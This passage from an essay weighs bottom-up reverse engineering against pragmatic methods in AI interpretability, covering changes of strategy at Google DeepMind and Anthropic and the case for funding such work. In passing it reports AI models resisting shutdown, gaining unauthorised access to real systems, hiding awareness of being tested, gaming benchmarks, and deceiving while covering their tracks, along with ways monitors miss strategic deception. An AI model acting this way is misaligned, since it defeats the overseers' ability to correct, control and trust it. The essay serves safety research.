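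But the two entries do not match the two traditions. The pragmatic entry includes the auditing game, in which some teams used SAEs, and Lee Sharkey appears in both. One year's headcount is also weak evidence of effort over a decade. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote of fifteen years of investment in interpretability, yet in April 2024 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called mechanistic interpretability "a small field, although growing quite quickly".

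There is even less data on funding. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention "millions of dollars" without saying how much went to each approach. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, but one investment is a poor guide to what either side has spent. The evidence is too weak to calculate results per researcher, but it does not support the excuse that bottom-up work has recently been short of people.

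### Assurance as a different goal

The *Shallow Review* lists the "target case" of reverse engineering as the worst case. Supporters of reverse engineering want to show that a model is safe even if it is trying to hide something. A partial success may be worth little for that purpose, whereas a misuse probe that catches most attacks is useful straight away.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described the goal as a "brain scan" likely to find a wide range of problems, including deceit and a desire for power. He compared asking a model about such problems to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. When he wrote, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might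 contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most 3% of them.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He compared simple methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger discovers many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

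A reader of Gao's post added that if developers use a signal from inside a model to decide which models to keep, or train against it, they favour models whose problems the signal misses. This limits how useful any simple detector can be. A developer who understood the cause of a problem could fix that cause directly and might be harder to fool.

Another reader doubted that the goal was attainable, arguing that no person can hold all the detail in a large model and that answering even one narrow question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Self-repair is a problem even for researchers who settle for likely answers, and the reader wrote that it is then unclear why the work should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic. This reader still wanted the work to continue, because its results seemed more likely to apply to future systems.

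Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. Better assurance is needed, but that need is not evidence that a particular research programme can provide it.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

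Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shared the ambitious goal. In December 2025 the company announced that the team had given it up as its main aim, partly because the team was disappointed with its own and others' progress.

The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. For months it had judged them by how closely they could reconstruct activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a user could do with an SAE at a given level of error. Larger SAEs also picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error was not just noise. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tested what SAEs could do, as in the test on harmful intent.

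It now recommends this procedure:

1. Choose a goal that matters for the safety of future systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested.
2. Find a task on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.
4. Develop a new method only if those fail.

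Researchers may also start from curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a prediction that would test what they have found.

Some of this resembles what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted. They suspected that mechanistic interpretability attracts people who like neat explanations, and Google DeepMind's team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques. But the team did not adopt representation engineering, and two of its four simplest methods don't use a model's internals. It also wants full reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among several", whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott advise planning on the assumption that it will fail.

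The team thinks the next researcher to join the field is more likely to help by working on a measurable safety task. This advice is not meant for the field as a whole, and it depends on how crowded reverse engineering already is, which the team concedes it finds hard to judge.

### What a task score can hide

Some critics think that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Both can be right, since a field can make most of its progress in small steps and still depend on a few large ones.

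The worry that baselines reward scores over understanding also applies here. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

The team proposes making understanding itself the task. Researchers can try to extract a hidden goal that someone else has trained into a model, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. This deals with much of the objection, but such tasks have shortcuts too. In the auditing game, a small part of the auditors' data consisted of obviously suspicious training documents, so Google DeepMind thinks some solutions amounted to an elaborate search.

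The Assistant Axis is a better argument for patience. According to Google DeepMind, the project began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", and the researchers spent a month or two trying things before they noticed the main direction of variation. They turned it into a defence against jailbreaks only later. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team supported the project, finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. The example also comes from top-down work, so it supports open-ended research in general rather than circuit analysis in particular.

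### When a poor record should count

How far a poor record should lower a funder's expectations depends on how soon a sound programme would have produced something. Suppose a funder starts by giving full reverse engineering a 10% chance of eventually working, and thinks that a doomed programme would have almost nothing to show by now 95% of the time. If a sound programme would also have had almost nothing to show 60% of the time, the new estimate is

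0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

If a sound programme would have failed to produce useful results only 10% of the time, the estimate drops to about 1.2%. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason as if the second case were true. The reader who worried about hiding leans towards the first, and counts an approach as "promising" if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

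Gao argues that the programme is progressing. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects contained 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team's test is also somewhat stricter, because it fixes everything outside the circuit at its average over all the training text, not just over similar sentences. However, the team trained new models to have simple circuits, and Gao accepts that this approach cannot scale to frontier models. He hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from which researchers could learn how to move up to the next. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

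In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire offered a different reason to discount the record. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers studied closely, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools. When the network has the same size and training data but a later, improved design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls it a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that researchers can describe language-model neurons concisely and predict when those neurons will be active.

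If this is correct, the field spent years building SAEs to untangle something much less tangled than it seemed, and the SAEs' disappointing results would be a poor guide to what bottom-up work can do next. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so tests by others are valuable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested single neurons on safety tasks in open models. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAEs had. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, without labels or a trained dictionary.

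### Finding what nobody was looking for

Researchers must think of a concept before they can compute a direction for it, so a contrastive pair for deception will not reveal a danger that nobody has imagined. This is the best reason to keep funding bottom-up tools, even if probes outperform them on every known concept. Nanda, who is critical of how SAEs perform on known concepts, calls them "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model.

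One of his examples comes from a project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They found features that were active when a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer when it should have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know something simple. They hadn't used refusals to find the features, so they hadn't simply selected ones that produced this effect.

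A newer method makes open-ended discovery easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with this tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without seeing the model's training data, so they did not need the shortcut available in the auditing game.

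This supports unsupervised discovery more than reverse engineering. The method does not trace circuits, and its inventors warn that the describing model's output may include things the activation does not contain, so they checked their findings by other means. Evaluation awareness was also a familiar concern by then, so the tool revealed unexpected cases of a known problem. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, had already argued that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each get something important right but also miss something.

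Researchers also find surprises with simple methods. Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to being shut down by reading its reasoning. In transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training, the team found some evaluation awareness and odd expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". Another simple method is to start a model's answer with words like "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. Google DeepMind says this was among the best ways to extract secret knowledge.

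Reading transcripts also works on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The search is impressive, but Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, so the result is weaker evidence about discovery than the Gemini transcripts are.

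All these methods depend on what a model writes, and models are writing down less of their thinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The point about simple methods was therefore stronger in 2025 than it is now. But the decline in written reasoning makes every tool that reads activations more valuable, including probes, so it does not favour bottom-up methods over top-down ones.

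### What risk reviewers rely on

If interpretability were close to providing assurance, it should feature prominently in companies' arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. None of the report's eight main claims is about interpretability, which would most naturally contribute through the alignment assessment, as it did in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

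METR, which evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, so evidence from inside the models was at most a secondary reason for their agreement.

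Interpretability played a more visible part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The summary *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that 25 of 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and that features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "cleanup to avoid detection" were active. Labelled features usually come from a dictionary such as an SAE, so bottom-up work deserves some credit. But these features helped interpret misbehaviour that had already happened, which is much easier than showing that a model will not misbehave.

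### Funding after Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused mainly on fully explaining how models work, but that over the past year it had shifted towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misalignment that models do not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies models at different levels of abstraction, which is close to what Zou and colleagues asked for in 2023.

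Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore got much of what they wanted from two leading company teams, although neither team concluded that representation engineering should take over. Their advice is still sound for projects that pursue better SAE reconstruction scores with no use in view, but it is a much weaker argument for further cuts to bottom-up work in general. When they gave it, in May 2025, Google DeepMind had only just begun to turn away from SAEs, and Amodei had said the month before that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability". Since then both teams have given up full reverse engineering as their main aim. A funder who believes that a sound programme would have produced safeguards by now should still put the money elsewhere, but one who expects such a programme to take another decade has more reason to support it than in 2025, because the companies are now less likely to pay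 for it.
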